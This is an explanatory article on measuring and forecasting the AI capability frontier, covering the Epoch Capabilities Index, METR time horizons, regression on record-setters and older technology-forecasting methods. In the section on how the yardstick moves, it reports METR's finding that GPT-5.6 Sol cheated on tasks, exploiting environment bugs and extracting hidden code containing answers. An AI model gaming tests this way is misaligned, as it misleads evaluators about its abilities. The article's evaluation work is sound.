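# Measuring the frontier of AI capabilities over time and forecasting from it

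## What a capability frontier is

A capability frontier is the best performance that AI systems have reached by a given date. When several attributes matter, such as skill in mathematics and programming, and price, the frontier is a set of systems. A system belongs to the set if no other system does at least as well on every attribute and better on at least one. A system is state of the art if it is on the frontier when it is released. A system is a record-setter on a single measure if its score exceeds every earlier score.

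Researchers fitted capability frontiers to other technologies before they applied the method to AI benchmarks (standardised tests of AI models). According to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), technology forecasting became a structured discipline after the Second World War because the US government wanted to identify technologies of military importance. Greer (1988), in *A Method for Estimating and Controlling the Cost of Extending Technology*, reviewed the early attempts to fit frontiers to data. Dodson and Graver proposed in 1969 to represent a level of technology as a curved surface, an ellipsoid, and in 1970 Dodson fitted a simpler flat surface to missile propulsion systems. Alexander and Nelson (1972), in *Measuring Technological Change*, used data on 47 American aircraft turbine engines to estimate an equation that predicts an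 engine's date from its characteristics. Earlier research at the RAND Corporation, where they worked, had found that the precision of cost and schedule estimates for weapons programmes depended partly on how much technical advance a programme sought. Gordon and Munson (1981) later studied computers from 1951 to 1980, and Knight (1985) studied 120 computer systems from 1963 to 1979. AI researchers now fit the same kinds of curve to benchmark scores, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks.

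Analysts use frontiers to measure progress and to compare developers. Epoch AI finds that the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Alexander and Nelson put General Electric and Pratt & Whitney about two years ahead of other American engine makers, and found that an early Soviet lead over the United States disappeared in the early 1950s. They ran the Soviet comparison twice, once with an equation derived from American engines and once with one derived from Soviet engines, because the two countries had stressed different characteristics and one country's weighting could favour its own designs.

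The last use is predicting when performance will reach a given level. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to models released up to June 2026, reaches 170 points on 1 January 2027, with a 90% range from 166 to 176. Extending the line assumes that the forces behind the past trend will persist. Alexander and Nelson declined to make precise short-term predictions from their Soviet and American lines and warned that military requirements and research budgets could change.

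### Three forms of frontier

The simplest form of a capability frontier is a curve of the best score over time. It rises when a model sets a record and stays flat until another model does. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 raised the ECI record to 150.0 in August 2025, GPT-5 Pro to 150.3 in October, and Gemini 3 Pro to 153.1 on 18 November. GPT-5.1 came out five days before Gemini 3 Pro, but its score of 149.6 was below the record, so it did not change the curve.

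A trade-off surface is the frontier across several capabilities at once. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch announcement for the model of that name, contains an example. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level academic questions, Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% with tools and Astra 57.2%. Neither model scores higher on both tests, so both lie on the frontier. Claude Opus 5 scored 73.2% and 63.6%, lower than Fable 5.1 on both tests, so it lies behind the frontier.

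With each added test, more models qualify for this form of frontier, because one unmatched strength is enough. Over a long list of tests, nearly every model might qualify. Two models also provide only two points on the frontier. Nobody has shown that a developer could build a model halfway between Astra and Fable 5.1, whereas an engine designer could choose among many compromises between thrust and weight.

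The third form is the best score at a given price or amount of computation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports what Astra cost to run on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions, at six levels of reasoning effort. These are the results with one of ARC Prize's two harnesses (a harness is the software, tools and settings through which a tester runs a model):

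| Reasoning effort | Cost | Score | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | $17,332 | 98.6% | yes |
| xhigh | $18,147 | 98.4% | no |
| high | $18,817 | 99.9% | yes |
| medium | $19,285 | 98.4% | no |
| low | $21,298 | 98.0% | no |
| none | $23,457 | 96.7% | no |

The best score is 98.6% on a budget of $18,000 and 99.9% on $19,000. The other four settings cost more than "max" and score lower. The table has no result for budgets below $17,332, so an analyst would have to extrapolate.

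### The average system and the best one

The typical new model can be well below the frontier. Epoch AI's data include twelve models from July 2026, with an average ECI of 154.7. That is almost eight points below the record at the time, 162.5, which Claude Fable 5 had set in June. The record had first passed 154.7 in December 2025.

The average also depends on which models developers choose to release. Google's lightweight Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 145.2, and without it the July average would be 0.9 points higher, although no system would be more capable. The record avoids this problem, but it depends on one model's score, so any error in that score is also an error in the frontier. Fable 5 holds the record, with a 90% range from Epoch AI of 159.3 to 165.8. Claude Opus 5, which came out in July, missed the record by less than a point and has a range of 158.9 to 164.7. These ranges overlap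 too much to show which model is better.

The older literature uses the term "state of the art" for both a true frontier and an average trend. Alexander and Nelson explain their idea with a true frontier, the minimum weight that the technology of a period permits for an engine of given thrust, but they estimate an average trend through the middle of their sample. Engines that appeared earlier than their equation predicts are "ahead of their time", and later ones are conservative. Because the line is an average, the best engines of any period lie beyond it.

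### Achieved and attainable performance

In practice, Dodson and Graver defined the state of the art by the physical and performance characteristics of development programmes completed in a given period. They had also considered defining it as the highest performance that anyone could have achieved at the time. As Greer reports their argument, they rejected that definition because people can look up what past engineers built but cannot objectively reconstruct what they could have built.

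This choice makes the frontier checkable, but it also makes it a lower bound. If the scores are accurate, attainable performance was at least as high as the frontier and may have been much higher. ARC Prize's tests of Astra illustrate the possible gap. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it selects, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. If ARC Prize had run only the Standard harness, the record would have been about 37 points lower. ARC Prize keeps both figures because the Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter harness measures a model with the features its developer designed for it.

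Analysts must also decide when an advance counts as achieved. Alexander and Nelson dated each engine by its qualification test, which normally lasted 150 hours, rather than by its first flight or a 50-hour preliminary test. They did so because passing the qualification test demonstrated that the technology was available for production. AI analysts mostly make a similar choice by using a model's public release date, which is somewhat later than the date the developer achieved the advance.

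Estimating the attainable frontier itself requires asking people for their judgement. *Methodology for Subjective Assessment of Technological Advancement* (Press, Harman and Nerlove, 1975) discusses how to select a panel of experts and survey them about potential advances, for projects that might need long development and might not be feasible at all. Such estimates can cover devices that do not exist yet, but nobody can check them against a record when they are made.

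### The continuity assumption

Alexander and Nelson made two assumptions about development. The first is that a limited number of parameters can adequately characterise a device. The second is historical continuity, meaning that the same parameters describe devices from different dates and that later development can begin where earlier development ended. They excluded basic research and invention, whose results they considered unique and unpredictable.

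AI models only partly meet the first assumption. Thrust, weight and fuel consumption meant the same thing in 1945 and 1965, but AI has no comparable physical quantities, so benchmark scores have to stand in for them. Benchmarks become saturated, which means that strong models score so close to the maximum that the scores hardly distinguish them. In OpenAI's table, for example, Astra scores 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2, the two predecessors of ARC-AGI-3. Two models released several years apart may therefore have no informative test in common. An index such as the ECI addresses this by linking many benchmarks into one scale, but comparisons across years are then only as reliable as those links.

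The evidence for the second assumption is mixed. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, found that Astra scored 59% on the programming benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 40% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra scored about 45 Elo points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval-AA v2, a test of economically valuable work. Under the standard Elo formula, that means Astra would win about 44% of head-to-head comparisons between the two. GPT-5.6 Sol also led all models in the quality of its presentations. So a new model does not always keep all of its predecessor's abilities.

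Alexander and Nelson note in a footnote that their method allows some "forgetting" as long as it is slow relative to learning. AI models probably satisfy that weaker condition. A curve of best scores cannot fall even if a newer model does worse, because the older model's score stays in the record. The assumption of no forgetting is safer for the frontier as a whole than for any one developer's sequence of models.

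A continuous frontier can still advance unevenly. Alexander and Nelson expected smooth progress, reasoning that users adopt a new technology once it becomes slightly better than the old one, so measured performance rises steadily even when the underlying engineering changes completely. The arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fits this pattern poorly. In Epoch AI's data, the ECI record rose by 3.8 points in the fifteen months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's o1-mini then added 6.6 points with a single release in September 2024. The estimates for the early models are rough, but a jump of that size is hard to explain by noise alone.

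### The statistical tools

A regression line is the straight line that best fits a set of points. The usual method, least squares, picks the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points. A point's residual is its vertical distance from the line, positive if the point is above the line and negative if it is below. Epoch AI's line through the record-setting reasoning models is at 160.1 on 23 April 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. The model scored 161.7, so its residual is +1.6 points, or about six weeks of progress at 14 points a year. The line follows the average trend among record-setters, so some of them fall below it. GPT-5.3 Codex, for example, set a record in February 2026 but has a residual of −0.9.

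A logarithmic scale places equal ratios at equal distances, so the step from 1 to 2 is as long as the step from 4 to 8. It suits quantities that grow by multiplication. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. If the horizon grows from one hour to eight hours in a year, it doubles three times, so the doubling time is four months. Steady doubling forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which is why Epoch AI takes the natural logarithm of the horizon before fitting a trend. If the slope of that line is b per year, the doubling time in years is ln 2 / b. In this example, b is ln 8, or about 2.08, so the doubling time is about 0.693 / 2.08, or a third of a year.

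A percentage score cannot double for ever. The logistic curve, a common S-shaped curve, rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again towards a ceiling:

S(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, t₀ is the date when the score reaches half the ceiling, and k is the steepness. With a ceiling of 100% and k equal to 2 per year, the score is 12% one year before the midpoint, 88% one year after and 98% two years after. Benchmarks have a known maximum, but for most technologies the analyst must estimate L from the data, and the estimate can be very wrong. Gordon and Munson fitted an S-shaped curve to computers and concluded that the technology would end up about 25% above the IBM 3033, a large computer of the period. By 1988, Greer had calculated from their index that performance had already risen by 4,340% to 6,200%.

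A quantile is the value that a given share of observations does not exceed. Nine of the twelve July 2026 models scored 157.3 or less on the ECI, so 157.3 is the group's 75% quantile. A conditional quantile is the quantile at a given level of compute, price or time. For example, 98% of systems at a certain price score no higher than the 98% quantile for that price. If analysts fit a high quantile instead of the maximum, a single outlier cannot move the frontier far.

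## Choosing the measure and assembling the data

To fit a frontier, an analyst needs a number and a date for each system. For the number, AI researchers mostly use the ECI, METR's time horizon, or the score on a single benchmark. The choice matters because the same models can appear to improve steadily on one measure and ever faster on another.

### A single benchmark score

A benchmark score is the percentage of a fixed set of tasks that a model completes. Anyone with access to the tasks can check it, but it distinguishes between models only within a narrow range of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that the first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. At the other end of the range, OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test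 of common-sense reasoning.

Between these extremes, equal steps in percentage points can still represent very different improvements. Going from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of a model's errors, while going from 89% to 99% removes ten elevenths of them. The usual remedy is to convert the score p, written as a fraction, to log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has 1, 88% has 2 and 99% has 4.6. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 to the log-odds, while going from 89% to 99% adds 2.5. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% becomes a straight line on this scale, whose slope is the growth rate k, so an analyst can fit it by ordinary regression.

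The formula often needs adjusting for guessing and for errors in the test. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing alone gives 25%, so a score of 40% is (40 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 20%, of the range above chance. If 4% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model scores about 96%, and the analyst should use that as the maximum instead of 100%.

Log-odds also magnify small differences near the maximum score. On a test of 43 problems, a model that misses two has log-odds of 3.0, a model that misses one has 3.7, and a model that misses none has infinite log-odds. The analyst has to replace the infinite value with a finite one. Treating a perfect score as 99% gives 4.6, and treating it as 99.9% gives 6.9. The data give no reason to prefer either value, so converting scores to log-odds does not make a saturated test usable.

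### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI covers a longer range by combining easy and hard tests. The statistical model behind it, from Ho and colleagues, gives each AI model one number for ability and each benchmark two numbers, a difficulty and a slope:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here C_m is the ability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A steep slope means the benchmark's tasks are similarly difficult, so a small gain in ability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

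For example, Ho and colleagues estimate an ability of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On WinoGrande, which has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, the formula predicts scores of 83% and 93%. On an imaginary harder test with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4, it predicts 3% and 65%. The same gap in ability produces a difference of 10 percentage points on the first test and 62 on the second.

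Researchers start with only the scores and use least squares to find the combination of abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduces them. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, after leaving out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Two models can be compared without a shared benchmark if other models link them. For example, if GPT-4 had scores only on old benchmarks and GPT-5 only on new ones, a model with scores on some of each would link them. The fit does not use release dates or data on computation, so it does not force ability to rise steadily over time.

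The benchmark scores alone do not determine the scale. Adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every slope while halving every ability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues set the scale by fixing WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. The published ECI uses a different scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150. Ratios of ECI scores are therefore meaningless, so a score of 150 does not imply that a model is 20% better than one at 125.

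The fit is good but leaves some patterns unexplained. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average R² (the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for) is 0.81. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that involves images. A single number can't show this kind of specialisation. Ho and colleagues think their estimates of the newest benchmarks' difficulty are too high, because few models do well on them yet. Many of the scores also come from outside sources that did not run every model in the same harness.

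Epoch AI has since switched the ECI to a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and narrows the range as it takes in data. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents this version, with better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, November 2026) reports that the new index depends on the value substituted for a perfect score, a problem that log-odds share. New rows may not be comparable with old ones, so it is safer to download the whole series again than to add to an existing file of ECI scores.

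### METR's time horizon

The time horizon measures AI ability in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced it using 170 tasks from three collections: HCAST (software tasks of many lengths), RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems), and SWAA (very short steps of software work).

METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task. The AI model then attempts each task several times, usually six to eight. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time t:

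P(success) = σ(β (ln h − ln t))

For each model, the fit produces h, the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and β, which sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon at any other success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, which is close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. The curve predicts 70% success on three-hour tasks and 30% on 48-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6) hours, or about 1 hour 11 minutes, so a user who needs the model to succeed four times out of five can rely on it only for tasks up to about a tenth as long as the 50% horizon.

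This equation has the same form as the ECI's, with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty. METR measures the difficulty by timing people, whereas Epoch AI infers it from AI models' scores, so the time horizon has a reference outside those scores that the ECI lacks.

The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon is how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish much faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, so a model's chance of success on any one of them can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

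In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and increased the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR calculates its uncertainty by randomly redrawing task families, tasks and attempts and refitting the curve each time. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the 95% range fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

### The limits of METR's task suite

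Even the larger suite has few long tasks. METR has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and uses estimates for the others. No task is longer than 30 hours. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its results that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. A model at that level succeeds at most of the tasks, so there are few failures from which to estimate where its success curve crosses 50%.

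With so few tasks, a handful of results can change an estimate substantially. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long in the original suite. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at nearly 60% of the tasks between one and two hours and at none between two and four hours, and the fitted curve gave it a horizon of 59 minutes. METR found a similar effect in its own data for Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes on the full suite and 7 hours 11 minutes without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Most of the difference comes from four RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the small number of tasks explains the difference.

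The estimated horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. In a March 2026 post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so the real failures there had forced the fit towards a shallower curve, which crosses 50% later. METR also tried curves that allow for such failures, which lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. Most of these alternatives give estimates within METR's published ranges, which are very wide. The version that best predicted results on task families left out of the fit used the same slope for all models.

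The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of its researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest times in such data are likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. One correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, but METR cannot rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data list the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the human sample is small and biased towards METR's peers.

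These errors affect the level of the horizon more than its growth rate. If METR's human times were all 25% too low, every horizon would be too low by the same factor and the doubling time would not change. The growth rate would be wrong only if the error differed between short and long tasks. METR cannot rule this out because most of its long tasks lack measured times. It acknowledges that it could therefore be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

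The suite also covers a narrow kind of work, namely self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can grade. METR (2026) reports that horizons for computer tasks that depend on vision are 40 to 100 times shorter. Results may also differ greatly on everyday work within AI research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), coding agents in October 2026 completed an estimated 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that automatically graded tests favour clear-cut tasks and so overstate what models can do in real work. OpenAI's figures are good evidence that a horizon from one set of tasks does not carry over to another. The gap between them and METR's does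 not measure METR's error, though, because the models and the way of judging success were different.

METR published a broader set of results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

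### How the scale changes the shape of the curve

The ECI and the time horizon produce very different pictures of the same progress. Ho and colleagues found that their ability scores predict METR's horizons fairly well, with an R² of 0.85, through the formula

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 C − 4.58)

The table applies this formula to an imaginary series of models that gains 0.5 units of ability every year. The last column gives the score that the ECI equation predicts for each model on WinoGrande.

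| Year | Ability (C) | Time horizon | WinoGrande score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.6 minutes | 82% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 16 minutes | 88% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 104 minutes | 92% |
| 4 | 3.0 | 659 minutes | 95% |

All three measures rank the models in the same order. Ability rises in a straight line. The time horizon accelerates, gaining 14 minutes in the first interval and 555 in the last. The WinoGrande score rises more slowly each time, by 6 points, then 4, then 3. The logarithm of the horizon and the log-odds of the score also rise in a straight line.

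More testing cannot show which column gives the true pace of progress, because general capability, unlike weight, has no natural unit. The spacing of ECI scores depends on the assumption that all benchmarks follow the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. Assuming a different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. If each benchmark could have a different curve, the scores would determine little more than the order of the models.

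The time horizon is measured in minutes, a real unit with a real zero, but a minute of human work is not a unit of ability. METR estimates a horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to the horizon, the step between these two versions would be larger than all earlier progress in AI combined, which is hard to believe. Minutes may still be the right scale for someone who wants to know how long a job a model can take over. The close fit between the ECI and the logarithm of the horizon is some reason to think that equal steps on either scale represent roughly equal gains in ability, but the evidence is weak because both rely on logistic curves and on tests with clear right answers.

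Some statements hold on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. These include which of two models is ahead, when the frontier first passed a given model, and therefore how many months a model is behind the frontier. For example, GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025 below the level that GPT-5 had reached in August, so it was at least three months behind the frontier on any such scale. Alexander and Nelson's estimate that two engine makers led their American rivals by about two years also doesn't depend on the choice of scale.

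A gap in months depends on when developers choose to release their models, and a different selection of benchmarks could change the order. It also doesn't show whether this year's improvement was larger than last year's. To claim that it was, an analyst has to defend a particular scale or show that the result holds on several.

### What each row of data needs

A score is hard to interpret later without a record of how the tester produced it. The table shows what a row of data should contain, using one of ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 as an example.

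| Field | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | 3 September 2026 | Places the model on the time axis |
| Test date | Published 3 September 2026 | Tests and harnesses change over time |
| Model version | GPT-6 Astra | Several versions can share a name |
| Reasoning effort | High | Affects both score and cost |
| Harness | Provider Adapter | Can change the score by tens of points |
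| Cost | $18,817 | Needed for a frontier at a given price |
| Score | 99.9% | The measurement itself |
| Source of the score | ARC Prize's own test | Developers and outside testers may use different settings |

The measured gap between two versions of a model can change when the benchmark is updated. In METR's original suite, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and the November 2023 version 8.5 minutes, an apparent gain of 57%. In Time Horizon 1.1, the gain almost disappears, with horizons of 3.5 and 3.6 minutes. A data file needs a separate row for each version of GPT-4 to show this.

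Analysts should record the test conditions when they run a test, because they may be unable to repeat it. When METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1, it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others.

A list of the models that nobody has tested is also useful. METR does not present its results as a complete record of the most capable models, and in mid-2026 it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. If an untested model would have set a record, the measured frontier reaches that level later than the actual frontier did.

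### How the yardstick moves

A change in how models are tested can look like a change in their capabilities. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness (the software around the model) and 99.9% in another. If an analyst plotted the 99.9% next to older models' scores from the Standard harness, part of the apparent jump would come from the change of harness. METR found smaller effects when it moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. On the same tasks, GPT-4o had a horizon of 9.2 minutes in Vivaria and 6.0 minutes in Inspect.

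Errors in the test questions have a similar effect. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems and reduced the hardest tier from 50 problems to 43. Astra's 97.6% is a score on the corrected tier, so an analyst should put it in the same series as older models' scores only if those models have been retested on that tier.

Faults in SWE-bench Verified can make a model's score too low or too high. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, choosing ones that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. These errors may not cancel out, and an analyst cannot correct for them without knowing which models had seen which problems.

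A statistical mistake can shift a whole series of estimates at once. Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting procedure included a penalty on steep curves. Most of the data for the strongest models come from tasks shorter than their 50% horizon, so a curve that is too shallow crosses 50% at too long a task length. When METR removed the effect of the penalty, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%, and those of earlier models changed less.

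The largest effect in METR's data comes from cheating. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same type of harness. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

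- Counting the cheating attempts as failures, which is METR's standard method, gives 11.3 hours, with a 95% range of 5 to 40 hours.
- Discarding them gives 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400 hours, because no data remain for several of the long tasks.
- Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours.

It helps to convert such changes into months of progress. In the Time Horizon 1.1 data, METR finds that the horizon has doubled every 131 days, or a little over four months, since 2023. Rounding to four months per doubling, a change in the horizon by a factor of r corresponds to 4 × log₂(r) months.

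| Change in method | Model | Effect on the 50% horizon | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the penalty on steep curves | Recent models | Up to 20% lower | Up to 1.3 months |
| Vivaria to Inspect, same tasks | GPT-4o | 9.2 to 6.0 minutes | 2.5 months |
| Original suite to Time Horizon 1.1 | GPT-5 | 138 to 214 minutes | 2.5 months |
| Leaving out public tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min to 7 h 11 min | 3 months |
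| Counting cheating as success | GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 to over 270 hours | Over 18 months |

The first four changes are small relative to the trend over several years, but they are large enough to alter a comparison between two models released within a few months of each other. How cheating is handled could alone determine whether the latest point lies on the trend or far above it.

METR considers none of its three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based partly on other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is reasonable for judging the risk from one model, but an analyst who chose the 11-hour figure because it fits the trend could not count it as evidence that the trend had continued. It is safer to choose the scoring rule before looking at the result, apply it to every model,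 and repeat the fit with the other scoring rules.

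## Fitting a curve of best scores over time

Analysts can draw a curve of best scores in several ways, which differ in which AI models they include and in how much a single score can move the curve. Epoch AI's ECI table of 1 September 2026 is a good test case because it includes both models that set records and models that didn't.

### The running maximum

The running maximum, or best score so far, requires no assumption about the shape of progress. But one score that is too high keeps the curve too high until another model beats it.

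The curve also depends on how often developers release models. Suppose developers' best unreleased models improve steadily by 14 points a year. With a release every six months, the running maximum lags them by an average of three months, or 3.5 points. With a release every month, it lags by about 0.6 points. Switching from six-monthly to monthly releases would raise the curve by nearly 3 points with no change in how fast the unreleased models improve. Releases have become more frequent. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year and o1 for just over three months, while the median stay at the top since February 2024 has been about seven weeks.

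Epoch AI also tried to reduce this effect by joining successive records with straight lines instead of flat steps. This works only up to the current record, because drawing the next line requires knowing the next record.

An analyst can fit a regression line to the daily values of the running maximum. Between o1-mini's release in September 2024 and Claude Fable 5's in June 2026, the line rises about 14.7 points a year. But the 635 daily values come from only 13 models, so a standard error that treats them as 635 separate observations is far too small.

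### A line through the record-setters

The more common method uses each record-setter once, at its release date. The least-squares slope is

b = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where tᵢ is a model's release date in years, yᵢ is its score, and t̄ and ȳ are the averages. Here is the calculation for four record-setters from Epoch AI's table:

| Model | Release date | Years since o1 | ECI | Fitted line | Residual |
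|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 0 | 142.67 | 141.87 | +0.80 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 0.638 | 150.00 | 150.64 | −0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 0.920 | 153.06 | 154.53 | −1.47 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 1.347 | 161.71 | 160.40 | +1.31 |

The average date is 0.726 years after o1 and the average score is 151.86. The numerator is 13.19 and the denominator is 0.958, so the slope is 13.8 points a year. Using only the first and last models gives a slope of (161.71 − 142.67) / 1.347, or 14.1 points a year.

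The close agreement between these two figures is only weak evidence that they are accurate. With four data points and two fitted parameters, the usual 90% interval for the slope runs from about 9 to 18 points a year. The slope is also sensitive to the first and last scores. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported an ECI of 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro, and later updates to the index raised it to 161.7. Using 160 in the table and leaving the other scores unchanged lowers the slope to 12.7 points a year.

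Epoch AI's own figure of 14 points a year comes from applying the same method to the 13 reasoning models that had the highest ECI when they were released: o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro (the March 2025 version), o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5. The slope is 14.2 to one decimal place, 13.9 without o1-mini and 14.0 without Claude Fable 5, so it depends little on either the first or the last model.

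The record has risen since that fit. Lee puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that these two models now top the index.

Ho and colleagues estimated a similar rate on their original scale, using data up to November 2025. They estimated that state-of-the-art models improved by about 0.6 units a year, which they compare to the improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. In Epoch AI's September table, GPT-5 scores 12.4 points higher than GPT-4.5.

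### Record-setters are a selected sample

A regression normally assumes that errors are as likely to be positive as negative. A sample of record-setting models breaks this assumption, because a model enters the sample only if its measured score beats the previous record. A model with a lucky score is therefore more likely to enter than an equally able model with an unlucky one.

Small changes in scores can change which models count as part of the frontier. In Epoch AI's earlier table, with models up to December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 152.0, two points below Gemini 3 Pro, so an analyst would have left it out. In the September 2026 table, GPT-5.2 scores 153.3 and Gemini 3 Pro 153.1, so GPT-5.2 beats the old record, although GPT-5.2 Pro, released on the same day, scores higher still.

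If selection raised every record by the same amount, the line would be too high but its slope would be right. The slope is wrong if the effect changes in size over time, as it probably does in the ECI series. When o1 came out, it was six points ahead of the next model, so luck is unlikely to explain its record. Luck is more likely to have played a part in Fable 5's record, because GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are all within 1.5 points of it. Lowering Fable 5's score by 2 points, with the other 12 scores unchanged, would reduce the slope from 14.2 to 13.7.

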